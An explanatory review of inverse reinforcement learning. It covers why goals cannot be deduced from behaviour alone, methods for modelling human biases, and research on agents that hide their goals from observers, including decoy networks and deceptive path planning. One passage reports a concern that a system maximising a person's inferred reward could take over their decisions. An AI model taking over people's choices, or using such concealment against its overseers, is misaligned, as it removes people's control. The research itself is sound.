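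Observing a person in a second environment can resolve some of the ambiguity between rewards when the planner is known, but when the planner is unknown, the ambiguity remains. If the gym doubles its price and the person stops going, all three explanations still fit. The person may be rational and prefer to keep the money. They may be anti-rational and keep the money because they would prefer to lose it. Or they may be following a habit that depends on the price. A planner can specify a response to every possible environment, so each explanation can fit whatever the person does next.

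The potential harm is large. Suppose one of the two places is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, and a system that books their evenings doesn't know which is which. If it always books the worse place, the person loses 2 per evening compared with the better one. If it alternates, they lose 1 on average whichever place is better, and no other plan has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a longer version of the same paper, prove that in general any policy's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss. Observing the person beforehand doesn't lower this bound unless the learner assumes something about the planner.

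### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this preference doesn't rule out an anti-rational gym-goer, even though that explanation seems needlessly complicated.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. The complexity of an explanation is therefore the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function.

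Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. Any program for a pair that fits the behaviour thus becomes a program for the policy with a short addition of a bits:

K(policy) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + a

A program for the policy becomes a program for the creature of habit with another short addition of b bits, which amounts to "ignore the reward and follow this policy":

K(creature of habit) ≤ K(policy) + b

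The creature-of-habit explanation is therefore at most a + b bits more complex than the simplest explanation that fits. If the simplest takes a million bits, and a and b are 100 bits each, the creature-of-habit explanation takes at most 1,000,200 bits. Similar steps give the same result for the explanation that the person is fully rational and wants to do exactly what they do, and for the explanation that they are fully anti-rational and want the opposite.

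A long list of habits could be simple to describe, because the shortest description may be a program that calculates what someone who loves training would do and then does it. The love of training is still in the program, but as part of the planner, and the reward function is zero.

A similar argument applies to the true explanation, which includes all of the person's real biases. If we reverse the sign of every reward and add a step in which the planner reverses it again before planning, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. A preference for simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes a person's goals from their exact opposite.

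Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the three in the table. Suppose someone trains on most evenings but goes to the bar whenever a colleague asks. The fully rational explanation is that they want to go to the bar on exactly those evenings, which requires no account of mistakes. A more sensible explanation, that they want to train but give in to company, has to specify how strongly company affects them and when. A full account of a person's real biases would need a lot of such detail. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

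People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Whether an explanation of the gym-goer seems sensible therefore depends partly on who is judging it, and the learner could not get information about the judge from the gym-goer's behaviour.

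### What the theorem leaves open

The proof shows that the strange explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but even a small difference could matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 10 extra bits would make the anti-rational gym-goer about a thousand times less likely than the rational one. However, which explanation is a few bits shorter depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that in a suitably chosen language the true explanation could be the shortest program. But whoever chose that language would already need to know the true explanation.

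Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that the creature of habit still does well, because following a habit takes no longer than the behaviour itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function also favours the creature of habit, whose reward is zero everywhere, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the person who always takes the best option.

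Nobody believes that people are anti-rational, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to a learner that knows nothing about how people plan. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a preference or an error. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

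Partial knowledge of human psychology can therefore help a great deal, because a learner that knows people procrastinate, give in to temptation and overestimate their chances has far fewer planners to consider. But that knowledge includes normative assumptions. Psychologists call it a bias when people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate, because they assume the digits have nothing to do with how much anyone wants it. That assumption is easy to accept. It is harder to say whether someone who drinks every evening and says they want to stop is making a mistake, and the answer determines what a system should help them do.

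Another possible source of information is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand, who can lose only if her opponent holds two particular cards. He has been betting confidently, and she decides to call his bet. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was relying on the cards or on his manner, but they would first need to know what the activity in her brain represents. It would be easier to observe what she does when she knows his cards, but this would settle the question only if the observer already assumes that she tries to get what she wants. Even treating people's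 lies as a clue to their values requires an assumption about why they lie.

Successfully separating goals from errors also creates a risk. If a system treats the gym-goer's occasional evening at the bar as a mistake, it can serve the inferred goal better by preventing that evening, and better still by taking over all the person's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann expect such a takeover from any system that maximises the reward of someone it treats as irrational. They note that their framework does not yet include anything like self-determination, which might count against taking over.

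### Giving the learner a list of biases

Before the theorem appeared, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had tried the most direct approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They gave a learner a short list of ways in which people go wrong and let it infer which ones applied. The simulated people could have false beliefs about which restaurants were open. They could also, like Alice with her paper, discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience.

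Suppose k is 1, and a person's route to the gym passes a bar. The bar is two steps from home and worth 6, and the gym is three steps from home and worth 11. As they leave home, the gym has a discounted value of 11/4 = 2.75 and the bar 6/3 = 2, so they set out for the gym. When they reach the bar, it is worth the full 6 and the gym, one step away, has a discounted value of 11/2 = 5.5, so they go into the bar instead.

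Evans and colleagues call a person Naive if they don't foresee that they would give in, and Sophisticated if they do. Suppose another route reaches the gym in four steps without passing the bar. When a Sophisticated person sets out, that route is worth 11/5 = 2.2 to them, which is more than the 2 they would get from going to the bar, so they take the longer way.

The learner can infer more from a person's route than from their destination alone. In the paper's example, a person heads for a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop, even though another branch was closer to where they started. If they had simply wanted a doughnut and known about both branches, they would have gone to the closer one. The learner infers that the person either makes very noisy choices or is Naive. If they are Naive, they must value the café more than the doughnut shop, but not by enough to resist the temptation.

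In another test, the person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to their preferring the café, while a model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54 per cent chose the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split and mainly shows that people don't simply count visits. The other experiments gave clearer results. In one, 120 people who knew that the person had accurate beliefs rated explanations involving temptation highest. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that information, and the three they gave most often matched the learner's three most probable explanations.

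All of these experiments compare the learner with human judges, so they show that the learner shares some of people's assumptions about other people, but not that those assumptions are correct. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the method's success is unsurprising, because the list contains only a few planners, none of them anti-rational. Their own theorem implies that any method has to restrict the planners somehow, so they don't intend this as a criticism.

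### Learning the biases from data

A list of biases can also omit the one that explains a person's behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft to let the student enjoy writing it again.

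Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the planner, assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption isn't sufficient, because an anti-rational person can also be consistent, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, the learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks, uses them to learn the planner, and then infers the rewards in the other tasks. In the other, the learner knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. It first learns to imitate a perfectly rational planner, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

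They tested both versions on simulated people moving around small grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve kinds of people. One was perfectly rational, and the others were inconsistent, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or noisy, or had one of these biases and noise as well. Each method received 8,000 examples of behaviour. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible:

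| What the learner assumes | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0 |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 |
| It knows the person's rewards in 7,000 of the tasks | 89.5 |
| The person is close to rational | 86.4 |
| Only that the person plans consistently | 2.6 |

The last row shows the theorem's effect in practice. Without the rational starting point, the network could combine any planner with any reward, and the rewards it found were nearly useless. A variant that trained the planner and the rewards in turn scored −3.9.

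The advantage of learning the planner was also smaller than it appears in the table. Every method in the table used a neural network as its planner, and neural networks plan imperfectly. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed near-perfect rationality, it scored between 87.5 and 98.9 on the five kinds of people who were biased but not noisy, beating both learning methods in every case even though its assumption was wrong. It scored only 8.7 on two of the noisy kinds, and averaged 71.9 overall. In 2019, then, learning a person's biases mostly protected against noise that a simpler model could have included. Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to make the approach more practical.

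The assumption of known rewards is also hard to satisfy when someone is hiding a goal. For the parent in the custody dispute, the learner might be given their goals for driving to work or buying food, and could learn from those tasks how they plan. But the parent considers the phone records only when choosing between the gym and the bar, so they plan that choice differently from the other tasks.

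### When irrationality is informative

If the learner has the right planner, it can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. A perfectly rational person who prefers the gym to the bar goes there every evening, whether they value it 0.1 or 3 more. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 goes on 52 per cent of evenings if the difference is 0.1 and on 95 per cent if it is 3, so the learner can estimate how strongly they prefer the gym from how often they go.

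Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many biases can make people's actions more informative about their goals than perfectly rational actions would be. They simulated eight biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 randomly generated decision problems. The learner had to choose among 64 possible reward functions and always knew the type and strength of the bias. After observing 30 actions, it inferred rewards more accurately from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour for at least one strength of seven of the eight biases. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. As an example of a helpful bias, Chan and colleagues describe a driver who looks only a moment ahead and starts to overtake or stays in lane depending on how much they like speed. A driver who plans further ahead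 does the same thing in either case.

These results show what is possible rather than typical, since Chan and colleagues compared perfect rationality with each bias at its most informative strength. The results also depend on the learner having a good model of the person. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and relying on the prior. But the model need not be perfect, as they also found evidence that a learner that assumes the right type of bias but the wrong strength still does better than one that assumes noise. This is encouraging for using psychology, which is better at identifying the biases people have than at measuring them in a particular individual.

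Chan and colleagues simulated people because they could have learned real subjects' true rewards only by making assumptions about the subjects' biases.

### People who fall short, are still learning, or look only a little way ahead

Three papers from 2026 replace the assumption that people act optimally with assumptions that name one bias or none. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several people who share the same goals and pursue them with varying success. The learner receives an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result, and doesn't model their mistakes. It keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits.

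Suppose two people have the same rewards for the gym and the bar, and these rewards are positive and add up to 1. The first person goes to the gym on 70 per cent of evenings and the bar on the rest, and their average reward is at most 0.1 below the best possible. If the gym is better, they lose 0.3 times the difference on average, so the gym can be at most 0.33 better. If the bar is better, they lose 0.7 times the difference, so the bar can be at most 0.14 better. The second person goes to the gym on 90 per cent of evenings and falls short by at most 0.05, which lowers the limit for the bar to 0.06. The difference therefore lies between 0.06 in favour of the bar and 0.33 in favour of the gym.

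Each additional person can only narrow the range of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the people vary suitably, the learner can recover rewards that make the best policy optimal or nearly so, even if nobody in the data comes close to following it. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy methods and methods based on ranking the demonstrators remain wrong by a fixed amount, while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. However, the range always includes a reward that values the gym and the bar equally, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain.

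The limits are normative assumptions expressed as numbers. Whoever sets them has to know roughly how well people are achieving their goals before the learner has inferred what those goals are. This may be feasible for robot operators whose skill an employer has already tested. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function, and then the method's guarantees no longer apply.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of films. It replaces the assumption that the person chooses optimally with an assumption about how they improve. The weaker version is that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward they lose per choice by not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. For example, someone choosing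 between the gym and the bar might lose at most 10 in total over the first 100 evenings and at most 100 over the first 10,000.

A learner can then identify the best option simply by guessing that whatever the person did last is best. In the example, a learner who followed these guesses for 100 evenings would lose at most 11, only 1 more than the person's own loss. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can find out how much better the gym is. Someone who knew from the start that they preferred the gym would have no regret and would behave identically whether they preferred it slightly or strongly.

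Their stronger version assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational about their current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate approaches the truth. If the learner knows β, it can then infer how much better one option is than another from how often the person chooses each. As in the work by Chan and colleagues, noise of a known form provides information that perfect choice would not. Both versions require the person to act increasingly on what they enjoy. Someone who keeps going to the gym because of the phone records gets no closer to the evenings they would enjoy most, and a learner that copied their last choice would keep sending them to the gym.

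Of the three papers, only *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), tests its method on recordings of people making decisions. They assume that a person has the same goals throughout but plans only a limited number of steps ahead, depending on the situation. They train several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. Another network then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

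They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated motorway. On episodes held back from training, the method's most probable action matched the person's actual action 64.7 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 per cent in the driving task. A standard IRL method that plans without a fixed limit scored 54.9 and 62.9 per cent. A model that copied people's behaviour without inferring any reward did better than both, with 68.9 and 79.4 per cent.

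Kim and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the recordings by comparing the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. In the crossing task, people whose foresight varied more between situations reported less anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30. The correlation fell to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how well people had scored. In the driving task, more impulsive people changed their foresight more when another car was near, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. But this measure of foresight was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model.

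The new method inferred rewards similar to those from the standard method, with average correlations of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the driving task. Allowing for limited foresight improved the predictions considerably but changed the inferred goals less. As with the taxi drivers, better predictions do not show which method came closer to what the participants wanted.

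## What can be learned from someone who acts to hide a goal?

The people in those crossing and driving experiments had nothing to gain by misleading the researchers. People often do gain from misleading an observer, and then their behaviour depends partly on who is watching.

Suppose a health insurer records where a customer spends each evening and raises the premium after every visit to the bar. Being seen there costs the customer 3, on the scale used so far, where an evening at the place they prefer is worth 1 and an evening at the other is worth 0. For a customer who wants to drink, the bar is now worth 1 − 3 = −2 and the gym is still worth 0. For one who wants to train, the bar is worth −3 and the gym 1. With β at 2, as before:

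P(gym | wants to drink) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻⁴) = 0.982

P(gym | wants to train) = e² / (e² + e⁻⁶) = 0.9997

A learner whose model leaves out the premium still gives a drinker only a 12 per cent chance of being at the gym on any evening. Like the learner that watched the parent in the custody dispute, it puts the probability that the customer wants to train at 99.8 per cent after three gym visits. When the model includes the premium, it predicts that almost anyone would go. Each visit then multiplies the odds on "wants to train" by only 0.9997/0.982, or 1.018, so the probability after three visits is 51 per cent.

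| Cost of being seen at the bar | Evenings a drinker goes to the gym | Evenings a trainer goes to the gym | Probability of "wants to train" after three gym visits, if the learner knows the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | 88% | 0.998 |
| 1 | 50% | 98.2% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 0.51 |

A learner that ignores the effect of being watched can even misjudge which of two people is keener to go to the gym. Someone who prefers drinking but is being watched goes on 98 per cent of evenings, while someone who prefers training and is unwatched goes on 88 per cent, so the learner would infer that the drinker is keener.

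The learner that knows the cost can still make progress, because the drinker occasionally goes to the bar even when watched. Under the Boltzmann formula, a watched drinker goes about once in 56 evenings and a watched trainer about once in 3,000. A single bar visit therefore multiplies the odds on "wants to drink" by 54, compared with 7.4 when nobody is watching. But because such visits are rare, 56 evenings with a watched drinker provide, on average, only about as much evidence as two with an unwatched one. A drinker who never went to the bar while watched would slowly mislead even this learner, which would be 95 per cent sure after 165 gym visits in a row that they wanted to train.

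### When the learner does not know the cost

The insurer knows its own premiums, but the customer may also care what a spouse, an employer or a court would think. An observer rarely knows how much all of that matters to someone.

The customer's choice depends only on the sum of two numbers: how much more they value the gym than the bar, and how much they mind being seen at the bar. The sum is −1 + 3 = 2 for a drinker whose second number is 3, and 1 + 1 = 2 for a trainer whose second number is 1. Both go to the gym on 98.2 per cent of evenings, as does someone who values the two places equally and whose second number is 2. If the learner considers 1 and 3 equally likely as the second number for both drinkers and trainers, and the customer keeps going to the gym at that rate, its probability that the customer is a drinker stays at one half, however many evenings it records.

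Concealment therefore causes two different failures. The learner that ignores the premium is confidently wrong, and a better behavioural model would correct the error. The learner that allows for an unknown cost has a reasonable model but too little information, so it needs another kind of evidence, such as evenings when the customer believes nobody is watching. Correcting the first failure usually exposes the second. This is still an improvement, because a system has a reason to ask or hold back when it is 51 per cent sure but not when it is 99.8 per cent sure.

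The learner can't avoid the problem by treating the wish not to be seen as one more thing the customer wants. A reward function that includes this wish would predict the customer's evenings very well while the insurer kept watching. But if the insurer stopped, the drinker would go back to the bar and the trainer would stay at the gym. As with the repaired buses, rewards that fit equally well in one environment lead to different choices in another.

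### When the cost depends on what the observer concludes

So far the insurer has charged a fixed amount for each visit, but people more often worry about what an observer will conclude. Suppose instead that the insurer watches for a month and then sets a surcharge proportional to the probability that the customer is a drinker. Half of its customers are drinkers. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone chooses perfectly, spends the whole month at one place, and assigns a value of 1 to a month at their preferred place.

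Each side now has to anticipate the other. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which the customers' choices are the best available given the surcharges, and the insurer's beliefs are correct given the customers' choices. What the insurer learns depends on the size of the surcharge:

| Surcharge for a known drinker | What drinkers do | Insurer's probability that someone at the gym wants to train |
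| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | All go to the bar | 1 |
| 1.5 | Half go to the gym | 2/3 |
| 3 | All go to the gym | 1/2 |

With a surcharge of 0.5, a drinker who switched to the gym would save 0.5 but give up 1, so drinkers go to the bar and pay the surcharge. This is a separating equilibrium, in which people with different goals behave differently, so an observer can infer their goals from their behaviour.

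A surcharge of 3 leads to pooling, in which people with different goals behave identically. Everyone goes to the gym, so the insurer cannot tell drinkers from trainers and charges each person 1.5. A drinker who went to the bar would gain 1 but pay 1.5 more, because the insurer would take them for a drinker. The insurer learns nothing about its customers' goals, even though it understands their incentives perfectly. Each trainer pays 1.5 that an insurer who knew their goals would not have charged.

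At a surcharge of 1.5, neither pattern is stable. If every drinker went to the bar, one who switched to the gym would avoid the whole surcharge. If every drinker went to the gym, one who returned to the bar would lose only 0.75 and gain 1. Half of the drinkers therefore end up at each place, and the insurer gets only partial information.

Trainers could set themselves apart from drinkers by doing something that drinkers wouldn't find worth copying. Suppose the gym opens at dawn, and a trainer would lose 0.5 by getting up for it, while a drinker would lose 2.5. If the insurer waived the surcharge of 3 only for people who came at dawn, trainers would come, but drinkers would rather pay the surcharge than get up early and miss the bar. An action therefore reveals a goal only if people with other goals would lose more by imitating it than they would gain.

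Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, find that the cost of deception also matters over many generations. In their model, people's preferences evolve together with their ability to hide them, and greater sophistication has a cost. They define the effective cost of deception as the cost of extra sophistication divided by the probability that it fools a naive opponent. If the extra sophistication costs 0.2 and works half the time, the effective cost is 0.4. Cooperation that benefits everyone survives only if a person would gain less than the effective cost by breaking it. The model assumes that equally sophisticated people see each other's preferences perfectly, which no IRL system can do.

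### The ratchet effect

People hide what they want or what they can do when someone will use the information to demand more of them. In the Soviet Union, a factory that beat its production target could expect a higher target the next year, so its managers had a reason to produce less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because the target goes up easily but rarely comes down.

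The same thing happens with prices. Suppose half of a bar's customers would pay up to £10 for an evening there and the other half up to £6. The owner doesn't know who is who, but an app records what each customer buys in January, and the owner can set each person's price in February. The owner will charge £10 to anyone who has shown that they are keen and £6 to everyone else, since selling to all of the rest at £6 brings in more than selling to half of them at £10.

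A keen customer who buys at £8 in January gains £2, and then gains nothing in February, when the price is £10. If they refuse in January, they pay £6 in February and gain £4. So they refuse any January price above £6, as the other customers do, and everybody buys at £6 or less, which means no January price reveals who is keen. An IRL learner that took each choice at face value would wrongly infer from a keen customer's refusal at £8 that the evening was worth less than £8 to them.

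The owner learns nothing in January because the customers know how the owner would use the information in February. If the keen customers cared only half as much about February, refusing would be worth £2 to them, and they would accept any January price up to £8. A price of £7 would then separate the two groups. The owner has to leave keen customers enough gain in January to make up for what they will lose later.

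### The buyer who feigns interest

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, put an IRL learner in a position much like the bar owner's. They simulated a buyer who first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches this choice and sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer then buys one of them. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, so a buyer who values the apple more values the orange less. The distances to the two fruits also add up to 10, and each step reduces the buyer's reward by 1.

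The simplest buyer treats the two choices separately, and the simplest seller uses Bayesian IRL to work out what this buyer likes. If the buyer walks eight steps to the apple, the seller infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to them and charges just under 8 for the next one.

A more calculating buyer anticipates this. Suppose the apple is one step away and worth 0.5 to them, while the orange is nine steps away and worth 9.5. Subtracting 1 for each step leaves a net value of 0.5 for the orange and −0.5 for the apple. The simple buyer would usually fetch the orange, revealing how much they wanted it. The calculating buyer takes the apple, giving up 1 now so that the seller will charge less for an orange later. They also hold back when they like the apple. If it is seven steps away, they choose it more often than not only when it is worth at least about 7.5, whereas the simple seller assumes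 that the threshold is 7.

Alon and colleagues then simulated a seller who expects such tricks. When one fruit is very close, the calculating buyer takes it whatever they prefer, so this seller sets the same prices as if it had not seen the choice. It still learns from the choice when the buyer walks past a nearby fruit to a distant one, because only someone who wanted the distant fruit would do that. Buyers' choices therefore reveal their preferences, at least partly, when bluffing would require a long walk.

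A still more calculating buyer, who anticipates the sceptical seller, can manage only small deceptions, and only when the two fruits are about equally far away. Otherwise they have to behave much like the buyer the seller expects. This suggests that each further round of outguessing helps less, at least in a task this simple.

Scepticism helps a seller only if they correctly judge what kind of buyer they face. A seller who expects an honest buyer to bluff ignores good evidence. Alon and colleagues mention their earlier work, in which misplaced suspicion made simulated agents stop trusting each other and lose reward. They leave open how closely people would follow these strategies, but cite an estimate that people reason on average about 1.6 levels deep, so an observer of real customers would have to expect a mixture of honest and calculating ones.

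### Facing an opponent

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies conflicts in which one side loses whatever the other gains. In cooperative IRL, by contrast, the two sides share a reward. The paper's main example is an attacker in a computer network, who may want payment details or may want to disrupt the machinery that the network controls. The attacker knows the goal, while the defender starts out knowing only which goals are possible and how likely each one is.

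The attacker has to weigh reaching the target now against revealing it, as a small game shows. Suppose they want one of two databases, each equally likely to be the target. Every night they try one database while the defender guards one, and they score 1 if they try the one they want and it is unguarded. If there is only one night, they should go straight for it, and they will succeed half the time. Over many nights this would give them away, because the defender would see which database they tried first and guard it from then on.

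An attacker who picks a database at random every night reveals nothing about their goal. They score 0.25 per night on average, because half of their attempts are at the wrong database and the defender is guarding the right one for half of the rest. In a long game, no strategy averages much more than that. In a two-night game, they can pick at random on the first night and attack the real target on the second, for an average total of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for attacking the real target both nights. Hiding therefore helps most early on, and the defender can expect to learn the goal near the end of the game, when there is little time left to use it.

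The defender also has trouble applying Bayes' rule. In the gym and bar example, the Boltzmann formula gave the probability of each action given each goal, but here those probabilities depend on the attacker's strategy. Zhang and colleagues point out that a defender who doesn't know this strategy can't calculate a posterior. Their defender instead looks for the actions that do best against the most damaging attacker it could face, and tracks one number for each possible goal in place of a probability. They report that in simulated network attacks, this worked better than existing methods that infer the opponents' rewards and then treat those estimates as certain.

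Passive observation may not be enough even when an opponent hides nothing. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) proves that if both sides stick to one fixed policy, even unlimited data can fail to reveal a reward that would help the observer plan. For example, an insurer that has never changed its surcharge has never seen how customers would respond to a different one. The paper proposes choosing informative interactions, but learning can still be slow. In the hardest cases, the loss from not knowing the reward shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the loss takes at least four times as many observations.

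Experimenting also gives the other side more chances to mislead. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), a leader must commit to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The leader doesn't know what the follower wants, and finds out by trying strategies and recording the responses. In an example that can be read as haggling, the leader sets a price between 0 and 1 for something worth 1 to the follower, who would get α by walking away. If α is 0.1, an honest follower accepts any price up to 0.9, so the leader learns to charge 0.9 and the follower gains 0.1. A follower who behaves as if α were 1 refuses every price above 0 and ends up paying nothing, which gives them the full value of 1 and the leader 0.

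Birmpas and colleagues show that the leader can't catch a deceptive follower by checking whether the responses are consistent with each other. The follower can achieve just as much with responses that perfectly fit some set of preferences, and can efficiently calculate the most profitable false preferences. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), a follower consistently imitates another type of person, and the leader learns the imitated type. Consistent deception is worse for IRL than erratic behaviour would be, because the learner finds a false reward function that explains everything it has seen.

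The leader can always limit the harm from deception by choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the follower does. In the haggling example this guarantee is worth nothing, since the follower can always walk away. A leader with a good fallback is much better protected, even though it may learn no more about what the follower wants.

Birmpas and colleagues assume that the follower knows a great deal, including the leader's payoffs and that the leader is learning. Few customers know that much about their insurer. But refusing a high price is a simple trick, and house buyers can think of pretending to have lost interest without an algorithm.

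### What hiding costs

The drinker would spend 88 per cent of their evenings at the bar if unwatched, but spends only 1.8 per cent there under observation, so concealment means giving up nearly all of the drinking they wanted to do. If hiding a goal always required giving up this much, people would do it only when the stakes were high. Several studies have measured how much software agents give up to hide a goal, and some found that the agents give up much less.

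In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) report the smallest loss of reward from deception. They simulated a network of five agents, in which one did the important work and the other four were decoys. An observer tried to identify the important agent by applying IRL to 500 recordings of the network's behaviour. They tested three IRL methods, including apprenticeship learning and maximum entropy. The network could mislead the observer and still collect at least 98 per cent of the reward it would have earned without deception.

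Stronger deception settings did not always cause the observer to make more mistakes. When the observer used a version of maximum entropy IRL with a neural network, it found the real agent in all 100 runs at the weakest settings, in none at a moderate setting, and in 42 and 22 at the two strongest. Picking one of the five agents at random would have succeeded in about 20. When two of the five agents were real, even a weak setting reduced the observer's successes, and at the strongest it succeeded in 4 of 100 runs.

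If an observer's method is known never to pick the real agent, the observer can rule out the method's pick and choose among the other four, which is slightly better than guessing among all five. The observers in these tests made no such correction and used standard IRL as if the network were behaving naturally.

The agent also lost little reward by hiding its goal largely because it had decoys. Kim and colleagues set the decoys' rewards at 1 per cent of the real agent's, so a decoy could behave oddly without losing much. A person has no decoys, and if they spend the evening at the gym, they cannot also spend it at the bar. Someone gives up less by hiding a goal if they make plenty of choices that they hardly care about but an observer takes seriously.

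In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that a single agent took longer routes when it had to hide its destination. One kind of agent preferred steps consistent with several destinations. Another mixed in irrational steps, and its path was sometimes more than four times as long as the direct one.

Liu and colleagues first tested these agents on an algorithm designed for agents that act honestly. They measured how far the probability of the true destination exceeded that of the most likely false one, averaged over the whole path. This lead was 24 percentage points for an honest agent, 16 for the agent that kept its options open, and about 1 for the most irrational agent. Greater concealment came with a longer journey, and even the most irrational agent only brought the two probabilities close to a tie on average. For every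 agent, the destination became clearer as the path went on, because an agent that has to reach its destination can't hide it indefinitely.

They then showed parts of the paths to 69 people, who knew that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, the participants did little better than chance. They identified the destinations of deceptive agents less reliably overall, and they were also less accurate than the algorithm about honest ones. Early in the path, they tended to believe that an honest agent was heading somewhere other than its obvious destination, presumably because the warning made them expect a trick. The participants earned $4 each and had little reason to try hard, so people with more at stake might do better.

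The economists' theory of revealed preference tests whether a set of choices is consistent with someone pursuing any stable goal. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) examines how a decision-maker can defeat an observer who uses this test. The observer has more confidence in an explanation that passes comfortably, and the paper shows that a decision-maker can make the true explanation only just pass by choosing slightly worse options than the best ones. The less accurate it wants the observer's reconstruction to be, the further its choices must depart from the best. In the paper's example, a radar studied by a hostile target hides the limits on its resources rather than its goal.

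In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the radar gives up a little performance to make it hard for an observer to tell that it is pursuing a goal at all. To the observer, it would look something like the creature of habit, who goes to the gym for no reason. The 2022 paper doesn't consider an observer who expects concealment, and leaves the resulting game to later research.

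All of these hiders are programs that calculate their deceptions exactly, and most are given the method the observer uses. People have less information and less patience, so they would probably have to give up more to hide than these programs do. But people can also hide in ways that the simulations leave out. The drinker could pay in cash, leave their phone at home, or drink in the kitchen. Each of these would be less trouble than an evening at the gym and would leave no bar visit in the learner's records.

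### Observers that learn or become suspicious

If a person hides a goal in the same way every time, an observer may learn the trick. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested this in simulated grid worlds where an agent repeatedly travelled to a secret destination and the observer updated its model after each journey. Existing ways of hiding the destination, including the one that keeps several options open, became much less effective over repeated journeys. An agent that only reacted to the observer's latest guesses always lagged behind, but one that anticipated how the observer would learn kept its destination hidden, and its paths remained competitive in length.

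This is encouraging for observers who later learn the truth, such as a guard who discovers in the morning which door the thief used. In these experiments, the observer learned the true destination after every journey. An insurer is never told which customers really wanted to drink, so it has no known cases from which to learn how they hide it.

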